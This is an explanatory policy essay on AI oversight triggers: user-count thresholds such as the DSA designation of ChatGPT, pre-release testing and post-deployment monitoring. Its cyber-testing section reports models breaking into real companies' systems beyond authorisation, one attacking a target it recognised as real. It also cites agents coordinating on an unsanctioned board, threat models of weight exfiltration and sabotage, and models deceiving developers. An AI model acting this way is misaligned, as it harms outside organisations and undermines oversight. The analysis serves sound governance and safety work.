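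OpenAI and MIT researchers had also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. Some OpenAI employees thought the study was too small and badly designed, and OpenAI didn't adopt the researchers' suggestion to remind people to take breaks for months. The evidence was weak, but it was enough to justify a reminder because reminders are so easy to add.

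### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI published its first estimates in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The Australian Psychological Society converted the first two shares in the table into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The same calculation gives the number for the third share.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
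|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers can't be added together, because some people show more than one kind of sign.

OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, checking them with outside clinicians, and using a detection system to flag matching conversations. The company warns that catching a useful share of the real cases means tolerating some false alarms. Because these cases are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms matters. If 100 of every 100,000 users were in distress, a system that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 190 people, more than half of whom would not be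 in distress.

The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. As OpenAI points out, every society has people in mental distress, so any product with 800 million users will have many of them. Some may turn to a chatbot because they are already struggling. To tell whether ChatGPT worsens distress, researchers would need a comparison group, as they did with rofecoxib, or at least figures from before and after a change to the product. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, criticized the company for leaving out historical comparisons and called for regular, perhaps quarterly, reports.

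The figures show how often ChatGPT's response could matter a great deal. OpenAI estimated that a new version of GPT-5 had cut the rate of undesirable responses in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. In a separate test of more than 1,000 conversations on the subject, 91% of the new version's responses met the company's standards, up from 77%. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would not give a sound estimate of how many still received a bad response. Nobody outside the company can work out that number, because the post gives the improvement in real use only as a percentage.

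A small live trial can miss these conversations partly because they are rare. An A/B test with 10,000 typical users would include about 15 people a week with signs of suicidal planning and seven with signs of psychosis or mania. Even if the new model responded badly to all of them, the average rating would barely move. But once a developer knows about the problem, it can write a thousand such conversations and test its models on them before every release. OpenAI has added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests.

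Later figures mostly measure how well the models respond, not how many people are in distress. In 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases after it gave the model more context from earlier conversations. But the child-safety group Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas of ChatGPT for Teens, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). The same week, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on that failure and OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of its product. If an outside group can find such faults by testing, the developer could have looked for them before launch.

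### Grok's images

The clearest example of a harm that grew with use involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X could ask Grok's account there to alter a photo, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photos. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

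*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualized. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made its own estimate.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | 11 days from December 29 |
| Images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
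| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of women, men or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

CCDH and the Times both used AI models to classify the images, and the Times checked a selection by hand. Their estimates differ mostly because they counted different things. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total covers some fairly mild pictures as well as very degrading ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports 12,995 sexualized images in the sample of 20,000, enough to make sampling error unimportant. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

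On January 8, X limited image creation on Grok's account to paying users, and the following week it said it would block requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates the second restriction to January 14 and reports that the separate Grok app could still undress people in images.

Testing could easily have caught this. Sexualized pictures made up around half of everything Grok posted, so a tester who tried a handful of such requests would almost certainly have seen it comply. xAI also didn't need millions of users to learn that people would ask for these images, because "nudifying" apps and forums for fake pornography had existed for years. The company didn't respond to the Times, so it isn't clear whether it failed to test the feature or released it knowing what it would do.

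Wide use determined how much harm followed. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake pornography, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok produced millions of images in under two weeks. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), said that earlier tools had never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. A strict check before release would have been the best protection, because reports would have come too late. The surge CCDH measured lasted 11 days, and the EU's Code of Practice gives a developer up to 15 days to first report serious harm to people's rights.

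The people in the photos often weren't Grok users, so the number of users would be a poor measure of how many people were exposed to this harm. The number of images posted, or of people shown in them, would be a better one.

### Finding harm after release

A developer can find unexpected harms most directly by studying its own conversation logs, but few users want strangers reading their chats. Anthropic built a system called Clio that sorts a large batch of chats into groups by similarity and has its model Claude describe each group. Analysts can read the descriptions to look for unexpected kinds of use. The descriptions show what people are doing with the model, but not necessarily whether they were harmed.

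*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried to find bad outcomes directly. AI models read past conversations to find users whose mood gets worse, then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong and group the causes. In these conversations, ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became obvious only when the user came back to complain that the data was gone.

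The study used only conversations from people whose settings allowed it, and these people may differ from other users. The method also seems likely to miss some of the harm OpenAI most needs to find, because a user who is being flattered, or whose delusions ChatGPT is confirming, may sound happier with every message.

Automated monitoring still needs people to check what it flags and notice what it misses. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also warn that removing names from logs doesn't fully protect users, because attackers can sometimes still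 identify them.

Dai and colleagues propose pooling reports from the public about a particular AI system to look for patterns, modelled on the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Researchers then analysed many reports together and found that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Similarly, 500 complaints that a chatbot encouraged someone's delusions, all made in the week after an update, would be much stronger evidence of a problem than a single complaint.

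Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on the patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must answer them, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from studying the complaints together. Chatbot users who have lost touch with reality are unlikely to report it themselves, so the system should probably accept reports from their friends and families.

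Incident databases cover the whole industry, but in less detail. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and includes near misses, while the OECD's monitor scans the news. One OECD entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), covers around 3 million images in a single record. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an unsolved problem. Until it is solved, the number of entries is a very poor measure of the amount of harm, even before adjusting for how much people use each system.

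Mandatory reports should be more reliable than news stories, but their contents depend on the law. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on harm that has already happened, so near misses don't count. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's report template asks about effects on users, whereas the OECD's framework asks about a wider range of people. A form that focuses on users is poorly suited to incidents like the Grok episode, which harmed people who weren't users.

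### Checking legal duties against real incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure whether companies meet nine duties taken from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They then searched the reports for keywords suggesting that a company had met each duty.

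In 77.1% of the AI incidents they reviewed, researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a product goes on sale. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators discovered 95% of the incidents. Companies often reacted once a problem became public, and 57.5% of cases involved a recall, suspension or withdrawal.

Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies found internally as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders found. They take this as a sign that internal monitoring may improve compliance, but warn that better-run companies may simply monitor more and comply more.

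A bigger problem with that comparison is that the study used how an incident came to light as one of its criteria for whether a company had been monitoring its product. A company that found its own fault would therefore tend to score as compliant almost by definition.

The 77.1% figure also needs care, because a news story may not mention monitoring that took place, and the AI Act didn't exist when many of the incidents happened. Faults that companies find and fix quietly rarely reach a public database, so the true share found by outsiders is probably below 95%. The study is decent evidence that the public record rarely shows whether a company was monitoring its product, but it can't show how many companies broke the law.

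### Stoica's case for regulating what AI does

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks regulators put too much weight on testing before release. In his Fortune article *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026), he argues that everyone is capable of crime, but the law punishes people for what they do. He concludes that no test can anticipate everything that might go wrong, because general-purpose AI can attempt almost any task, in any setting, with tools that may not have existed when it was certified.

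Stoica would retain testing as a baseline and add continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in real use. He wants rules to target demonstrable harms and to "scale obligations with impact, autonomy, and exposure". Companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly would get some legal protection. He doesn't say how to measure exposure or where to set the thresholds.

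Stoica has a commercial interest in the outcome. He is co-founder and executive chairman of Arena, Databricks and Anyscale, all of which do business in AI. Arena is best known for ranking models by users' votes, so it could benefit from rules that require independent assessment in real use. That interest doesn't make his argument wrong. However, votes measure what users like, and OpenAI relied on a similar measure when it released the sycophantic update.

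The April 2025 episode supports Stoica's main point, since OpenAI's tests missed a fault that users found in days. It fits less well with another of his principles, that regulation should cover only conduct that would be illegal for a human. Flattering someone or agreeing with their conspiracy theory is usually legal, so his approach might leave out one of the best examples of a harm discovered through use. The Grok episode is evidence against giving testing less weight, because a simple test would have prevented most of it.

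The comparison with people is also weaker than it sounds. As Stoica acknowledges, drivers and doctors must show that they are qualified before they start work. A fault in a popular model can also affect millions of conversations before anyone investigates the first complaint, whereas a careless doctor harms one patient at a time.

### The public as test subjects

If developers find faults by releasing products, they are testing those products on the public. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI adjusted a product with hundreds of millions of users and unintentionally harmed the mental health of some of them. Volunteers in a drug trial know that they are in one, and researchers watch them for side effects. The people who got the GPT-4o update weren't told that the model had changed, and many of the people in Grok's pictures had never used Grok.

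This is a strong objection to using release as a substitute for testing. It is a weaker objection to monitoring, because testing will never find every fault. Whatever the law says, users will be the first to encounter the remaining faults, and they are better off if somebody is looking for the harm. Dai and colleagues argue that consent should be continuous, with people able to object to a system after release and have those objections count.

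A developer can also limit how many people are exposed to a new fault. If OpenAI had given its April update to 1% of its users, about 5 million people would have received it in the first week instead of 500 million. That is still more than enough people to notice that a chatbot has started flattering its users. Even a harm that affected one user in 10,000 would have produced about 500 cases, which OpenAI could have found if it was looking for them.

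## Risks that do not depend on the number of users

Releasing a model to 1% of users first is a good way to catch a fault like flattery, which harms most people only slightly. It doesn't help if a model can do serious damage before it has any users, or with only one. These cases are the best argument against making the volume of use the main trigger for oversight.

### METR's argument for acting before release

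METR, the nonprofit evaluator, made the argument in January 2025. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* begins with products such as cars and children's toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. It makes sense to test such a product shortly before it goes on sale. But an AI model can endanger outsiders while it is still inside the company that built it:

- Somebody could steal the model's weights, or the secrets needed to build a similar model, and use them to do harm.
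- Employees could misuse the model. METR adds that society probably doesn't want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems.
- An AI agent working inside the company could pursue a goal that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. This could happen even during training.

A duty triggered by user numbers would miss these risks, and so would one that begins at release. METR considers testing before release necessary but too late to address them. It wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, secure their existing weights before building a more powerful model, and test for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely. These duties are based on the stage of development, but they start earlier than most current ones.

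Rules for earlier stages are harder to enforce because only the company knows when its staff began to rely on a model, whereas its release is public. METR therefore asks for more disclosure and much stronger protection for whistleblowers, though it accepts that secrecy gives a model some protection against theft. SB 53 now requires large developers in California to assess the risks of internal use, but outsiders still depend heavily on what a company lets them see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic didn't remove anything, and its newer agreement with METR has no veto.

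METR points out that governments require strict security from people who study dangerous pathogens long before anyone uses the research. The comparison with AI is fair only if AI models are dangerous enough to require similar precautions. In January 2025, the evidence that they are came mostly from experiments and forecasts.

### Tests that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026, three developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The table is based on the companies' own accounts.

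| Developer | Disclosed | Who was affected | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July and September | Three organisations, and others in a fourth incident | Mistaken internet access, and later also misaligned behaviour |
| Meta | August | A third-party service | Mistaken internet access |
| Google | September | Three companies | The model took them for authorised targets |

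The models were doing exercises in which they had to retrieve information from a fictional organisation. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they did have it, and they attacked real targets. The same outside firm, Irregular, was involved in all of these tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model had broken into real systems. In the most serious case, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another run affected 15 outside computer systems. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had noticed anything.

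Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. After finding it, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's model internet access, according to The News. Google's incidents took place in May, but the company confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. An Irregular spokesperson said the firm had notified the developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google said that the model stopped once it found that the systems belonged to real companies, that it did no damage, and that its behaviour was not misalignment (Xinhua, 2026, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*).

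Anthropic also explained the incidents fairly mildly at first. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that its models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were reckless in pursuing their task. One model recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Another stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the incident from earlier points.

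Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs at the British government's AI Security Institute, the company's Claude Mythos 5 model went beyond what the testers had authorised, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Allowing for the small sample, that implies a rate of roughly 11% to 35% in tests of this kind. A mistake in the setup can't explain this, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

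None of this required public users, and some of the models may never have any. The model mainly responsible for a similar breach in July, at the AI company Hugging Face, was an internal prototype that its developer never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A duty that begins at release, or at a million users, would never have applied to it.

The incidents are weaker evidence for catastrophic risk. The damage the companies have described was limited, and Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals beyond the exercise or hiding what they had done. It thinks such incidents are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

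Anthropic was running these exercises to prepare for release, so a law that simply required more testing would have created more opportunities for this kind of accident. The models ran without the public versions' safeguards because the aim was to measure what they could do. Anthropic later found that the filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. An hour of testing was therefore probably more dangerous to outsiders than an hour of ordinary use. The same argument is traditionally made for watching test cars more closely than deployed ones.

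Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. When researchers later simulated one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic could build that test only because it knew what had gone wrong.

A more useful rule might apply whenever a developer switches off a model's safeguards. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company authorises weaker safeguards during testing. Outside testers must now meet requirements set by Anthropic before they run an unreleased model without its cyber safeguards. These requirements apply during development, so they would protect the public however many users the model later had.

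### When one user is enough

Some harms require only one capable and malicious person. Ball and Ramakrishnan include help with developing or using biological weapons among the risks that frontier AI may soon pose. If a model gave one person the help they needed to start an epidemic, the harm would depend little on how many other people used the model.

In the expected-harm formula, an extreme severity can make up for a tiny exposure. In this invented example, both systems have the same event rate:

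| | Popular chatbot | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 100 |
| Chance of a fatal event per user per year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Deaths per event | 1 | 1 million |
| Expected events per year | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |

If a restricted model had a millionth as many users as a widely used one, but each harmful event were a million times worse, a regulator who looked only at user numbers would ignore the restricted model.

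A regulator who relied on incident reports would do no better. The restricted model has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an attack in any year, so there would almost certainly be nothing to report. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 years without an attack to show that the chance was no higher than that. If an attack did happen, it would be too late for regulation to prevent the harm.

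This calculation is weak because it depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly. If the chance per user were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the expected deaths would fall from 100 a year to 0.1. People who disagree about the probability by a factor of a thousand will disagree about whether the restricted model deserves any attention at all, and they can't use the formula to find out who is right.

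Before release, regulators can test whether a model has a dangerous capability and ask who will be able to use it. A would-be attacker will deliberately look for a suitable model. If anyone can sign up for a service, an attacker can use it whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. The conditions of access therefore matter more than the number of users.

Testing before deployment can prevent outsiders from using a company's service for cybercrime or to spread knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, as METR acknowledges. But such testing comes too late if the attacker is an employee or has stolen the weights.

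### Steps that a developer can't reverse

OpenAI could reverse its sycophantic update quickly because ChatGPT runs on computers that the company controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run their own copies, which the developer can't withdraw.

METR points out that some earlier steps are also hard to reverse. A company can stop using a model, but as long as it keeps the weights, somebody could steal them.

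| Step | How to reverse it | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model and storing its weights | Delete every copy | None from that model, if no copy has escaped |
| Internal use | Stop using the model | Theft of the stored weights, and harm already done |
| Hosted public service | Withdraw the service | Theft of the stored weights, and harm already done |
| Published weights | Impossible | Anything that a person with a copy can do |

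Suppose a law required a review for dangerous capabilities once a model reached a million users. If a hosted model failed the review, its developer could take it offline the same day, but if the developer had published the weights, there might already be thousands of copies, and the reviewers could do little except warn people. When a single user could cause the harm, oversight therefore has to come before anyone can download the weights.

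Safeguards built into published weights may not last. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training with a few examples of harmful behaviour, which could cost as little as $200. Evaluators should therefore test a model without its safety training before its developer publishes the weights, because the public will effectively receive that version too. This test isn't necessary for a model too weak to be harmful, since there is little reason to recall its weights, even though publishing them is just as permanent.

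A developer may also lose control of a model's weights without deciding to publish them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as an example. It worries that companies could create a dangerous model, by accident or deliberately for safety research, and then lose control of it. It therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development begins.

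### Objections to acting early

A rule that applies before training has to rely on a forecast. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the nature of the dangerous properties that frontier models might develop is still "murky and contested". In some experiments, for example, models appear to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but researchers disagree about whether this predicts how models will behave in practice. Anthropic's experience is also discouraging, because a developer that can miss a serious problem when examining a finished model will probably miss more when the model doesn't exist yet.

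Early rules also catch harmless systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models above SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations are particularly likely to be capable of catastrophe. As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross a fixed threshold, and officials may spend their time on ordinary models. The bill's sponsors tried to reduce this problem by adding a second condition for coverage, that the computing used in training cost at least $100 million.

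The threshold can also miss dangerous systems, especially if developers use AI internally to do research. A covered model might help discover a much more efficient training method, and its successor might then fall below the threshold despite being more capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should cover the successor because a covered model helped create it. They also ask how to count failed training runs, or the computing used to generate training data. A legislature could answer these questions, but companies would have an incentive to favor answers that exempt them.

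The harm from a mistaken forecast depends on what the law requires. Wrongly banning a training run deprives the public of the model's benefits, while wrongly requiring a company to secure its weights or describe its plans takes some of the company's time and money. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks before clearly dangerous properties emerge. That supports early duties to provide information more than early bans.

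More fundamentally, acting early does little about diffuse harms. No security rule would have stopped GPT-4o from flattering its users, and nobody reviewing it before training could have estimated how many of them would become dependent on it. Even the Centre for Future Generations accepts that some problems appear only in use. It mentions Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users and tried to seduce them, and how quickly people got around ChatGPT's safeguards after its release. It also expects AI agents to keep learning while they work, which would make a check at one fixed stage less informative.

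### Counting internal agents as exposure

An AI agent that can reach other people's computers adds to exposure even if its developer is the only user. A regulator could record how many such agents a company runs, how many hours they run and what permissions they have.

Measuring use in agent-hours instead of public users would make a large difference in the Hugging Face case. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If all of them had run continuously, they would have accumulated about 100,000 agent-hours, while the number of public users would have been zero.

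The number of agents isn't enough to measure risk, because agents can cooperate. In one case, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Agents working together may be able to do things that the same number working separately can't, so doubling their number might more than double the risk. Earlier accounts had put the number of attackers at one or two, which suggests that counting them is difficult.

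Permissions matter even more. The table calculates an event rate from the published figures in three ways.

| What counts as exposure | Number | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Runs in Anthropic's first review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Mythos 5 runs at the UK institute, with internet access | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

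The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the models and tasks differed and a transcript may record only part of a run. But the first row makes the danger look negligible because it includes a huge amount of activity that had little chance of affecting outsiders. A regulator who counted every internal hour equally would underestimate the danger in the same way. An hour in which an agent can reach the internet without safeguards should count for far more than an hour in a sealed environment.

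The permissions a company records may be wrong. Anthropic believed its models had no internet access during the tests at Irregular, so under a rule based on declared permissions, it would have reported no exposure to the outside world. The company would have to check regularly that its sealed environments were sealed, and the regulator would need a way to verify the checks.

A regulator would also need to count harmful events as well as hours. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. A regulator could combine these logs with data on hours and permissions to tell whether agents were becoming safer or just getting fewer chances to cause harm.

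Counting agents would help least with theft and with malicious employees. An employee might need only an hour with the model, which would add little to the company's total hours of operation. A model's weights can be stolen from a server even if nobody has ever run the model. The duty to protect them has to begin as soon as they are worth stealing, which may be before training has finished.

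## Duties triggered by user numbers, and how use is counted

Some harms, unlike the theft of a model's weights, spread through a large public, so a law can wait to impose duties until a service has many users. Several laws now do this. The most developed is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers search engines, social networks, marketplaces and other services that carry information from third parties. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the act's strictest rules. It was the first generative AI service to fall under them, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

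### The threshold of 45 million users

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU over six months. That was about 10% of the EU's population when legislators chose it, and the Commission must adjust the number if the population changes by 5% or more. *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (European Commission, 2025) describes the threshold as based exclusively on reach. Legislators assumed that a service used by a tenth of the population can harm society in ways that a smaller one can't, whatever it offers.

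Under the text of the act from the Council of the European Union, a user is anyone who sees or hears something on the service at least once in the month, even if they have no account and don't click on anything. Somebody who uses both the app and the website should count once "where possible". A company may leave out bots if it can do so without extra tracking. For a search engine, the people who view the results count, but the owners of the websites in those results do not.

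Designation works as follows:

1. Every platform and search engine publishes its EU user count at least once every six months.
2. If the count reaches 45 million, the Commission consults the country where the company is based and adopts a decision that names the service. It can also rely on other evidence, in which case the company gets ten working days to respond.
3. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company.
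4. If the service stays below 45 million for a full year, the Commission must end the designation, and the duties lapse four months later.

A designated company must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates in the EU. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must act on the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit every year, and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its global annual revenue for breaking the rules.

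The company must repeat its risk assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The second requirement is tied to a stage of development, but it applies only to heavily used services. A service with 10 million users can launch the same feature without an assessment. Even for a heavily used service, the Commission doesn't have to approve the assessment before the launch.

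Above 45 million users, almost none of a platform's duties under the DSA grow with use. Roblox, a games platform with 46.6 million users, faces the same kinds of duties as YouTube, which has 416.6 million. The main exception is the annual fee that companies pay for their own supervision, which depends partly on user numbers.

### ChatGPT's 314 days

OpenAI publishes a user count for ChatGPT's search feature, launched in October 2024. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the company reported 11.2 million monthly users as of the end of that month and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025.

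The next figure for ChatGPT was 120.4 million monthly users, for the six months to September 2025. Travel Tomorrow reproduces a social media post quoting it on October 21, 2025, but Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* dates its publication to the next day. The Commission designated the service 314 days after the earlier date. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, more than 14 months after the company first declared a number above the threshold.

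ChatGPT search probably passed the 45 million threshold even earlier, by March 2025, because the six-month average of 41.3 million included months when the feature was new and had few users. Averaging over six months is a reasonable way to smooth out a temporary surge, but it means a fast-growing product crosses the threshold later.

The Commission can move more quickly. It designated the clothing retailer Shein about two months after Shein reported 108 million users in February 2024. In its November 2025 review, the Commission cited Shein and another marketplace, Temu, as evidence that designation was fast and effective. OpenAI's user count had been public for about four weeks by then.

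The delay was mainly over whether a service that writes its own answers is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) identifies this as the real question and calls the case on user numbers unambiguous. The Commission had hoped to settle the question by the end of March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was still deciding in late April, when OpenAI declared about 159 million users.

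A numerical threshold therefore works quickly only if officials already know which legal category a product belongs to. While the Commission was working out the category, the declared number of users grew by almost a third, to 159.1 million. It has since reached 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Legislators could make the duties start automatically when a company publishes a high enough count, but a company that disputed its category would probably ignore them until a court ruled.

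Enforcement can take even longer. The Commission designated Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products.

### Whether the duties cover conversation

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", because it can answer questions by searching the web. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries. The 159.1 million figure covers only people who used search, and nobody has published an equivalent number for the whole service.

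Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election. The answer should now fall under the DSA. If the user then discusses whom to vote for, that conversation may not be covered, even though misinformation could do more damage there.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the duties could reach further. The Commission doesn't appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions, and a company has to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which could include the chat function. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. The Commission had not published its ChatGPT decision by early November, so outsiders can't check its reasoning.

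The harms that came to light in 2025, such as flattery and emotional dependence, arose in conversation and had little to do with web search. The DSA expressly covers mental well-being, but under a narrow reading, OpenAI could comply by assessing only what happens when ChatGPT searches the web. The Commission's reasoning may also leave out an AI companion that never searches the web, even if it has 100 million users.

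The Commission's other option was to call ChatGPT a platform, as it does social networks. Stan argues that this would have helped OpenAI, since platform law protects companies from liability for material their users upload, and the label would have implied that a chatbot's answers are somebody else's content. Lorente and Gardhouse consider ChatGPT a mixture of the two. Its users can build and share customized versions, called custom GPTs, which resembles what people do on a platform. But the number of people who use custom GPTs is unknown, so it isn't clear whether that part of the service would pass 45 million users by itself.

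### User thresholds in other laws

Four other laws attach duties to user numbers, and they differ in whom they count and over what period.

| Law | Trigger | What it can start |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Risk assessments, audits and access for researchers |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU, or many registered end users | Designation as a model with systemic risk |
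| China's measures on human-like AI services | 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users | A safety assessment for the provincial regulator |
| California's AI Transparency Act | More than 1 million monthly visitors or users | A free detection tool and labels for AI-generated images, video and audio |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | An average of 1 million daily users in Korea, or enough revenue | A local representative, for foreign companies |

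The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above its compute threshold, but the Commission can also designate a model that used less. Annex XIII lists seven criteria, two of which concern use. One is the model's impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The other is the number of registered end users, for which the Act gives no figure. Neither is enough by itself, because the Commission must still decide that the model's capabilities or impact match those of a model above the compute threshold. But the two criteria help the Commission designate a model that was fairly cheap to train and has become important to the economy.

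China's rules cover AI companions, virtual partners and similar services that offer continuing emotional interaction, but not ordinary customer service or work assistants. A December 2025 draft set thresholds of 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and the final version kept both. Five agencies issued the final version in April 2026, and it took effect on July 15, according to a translation by the law firm City-Yuwa.

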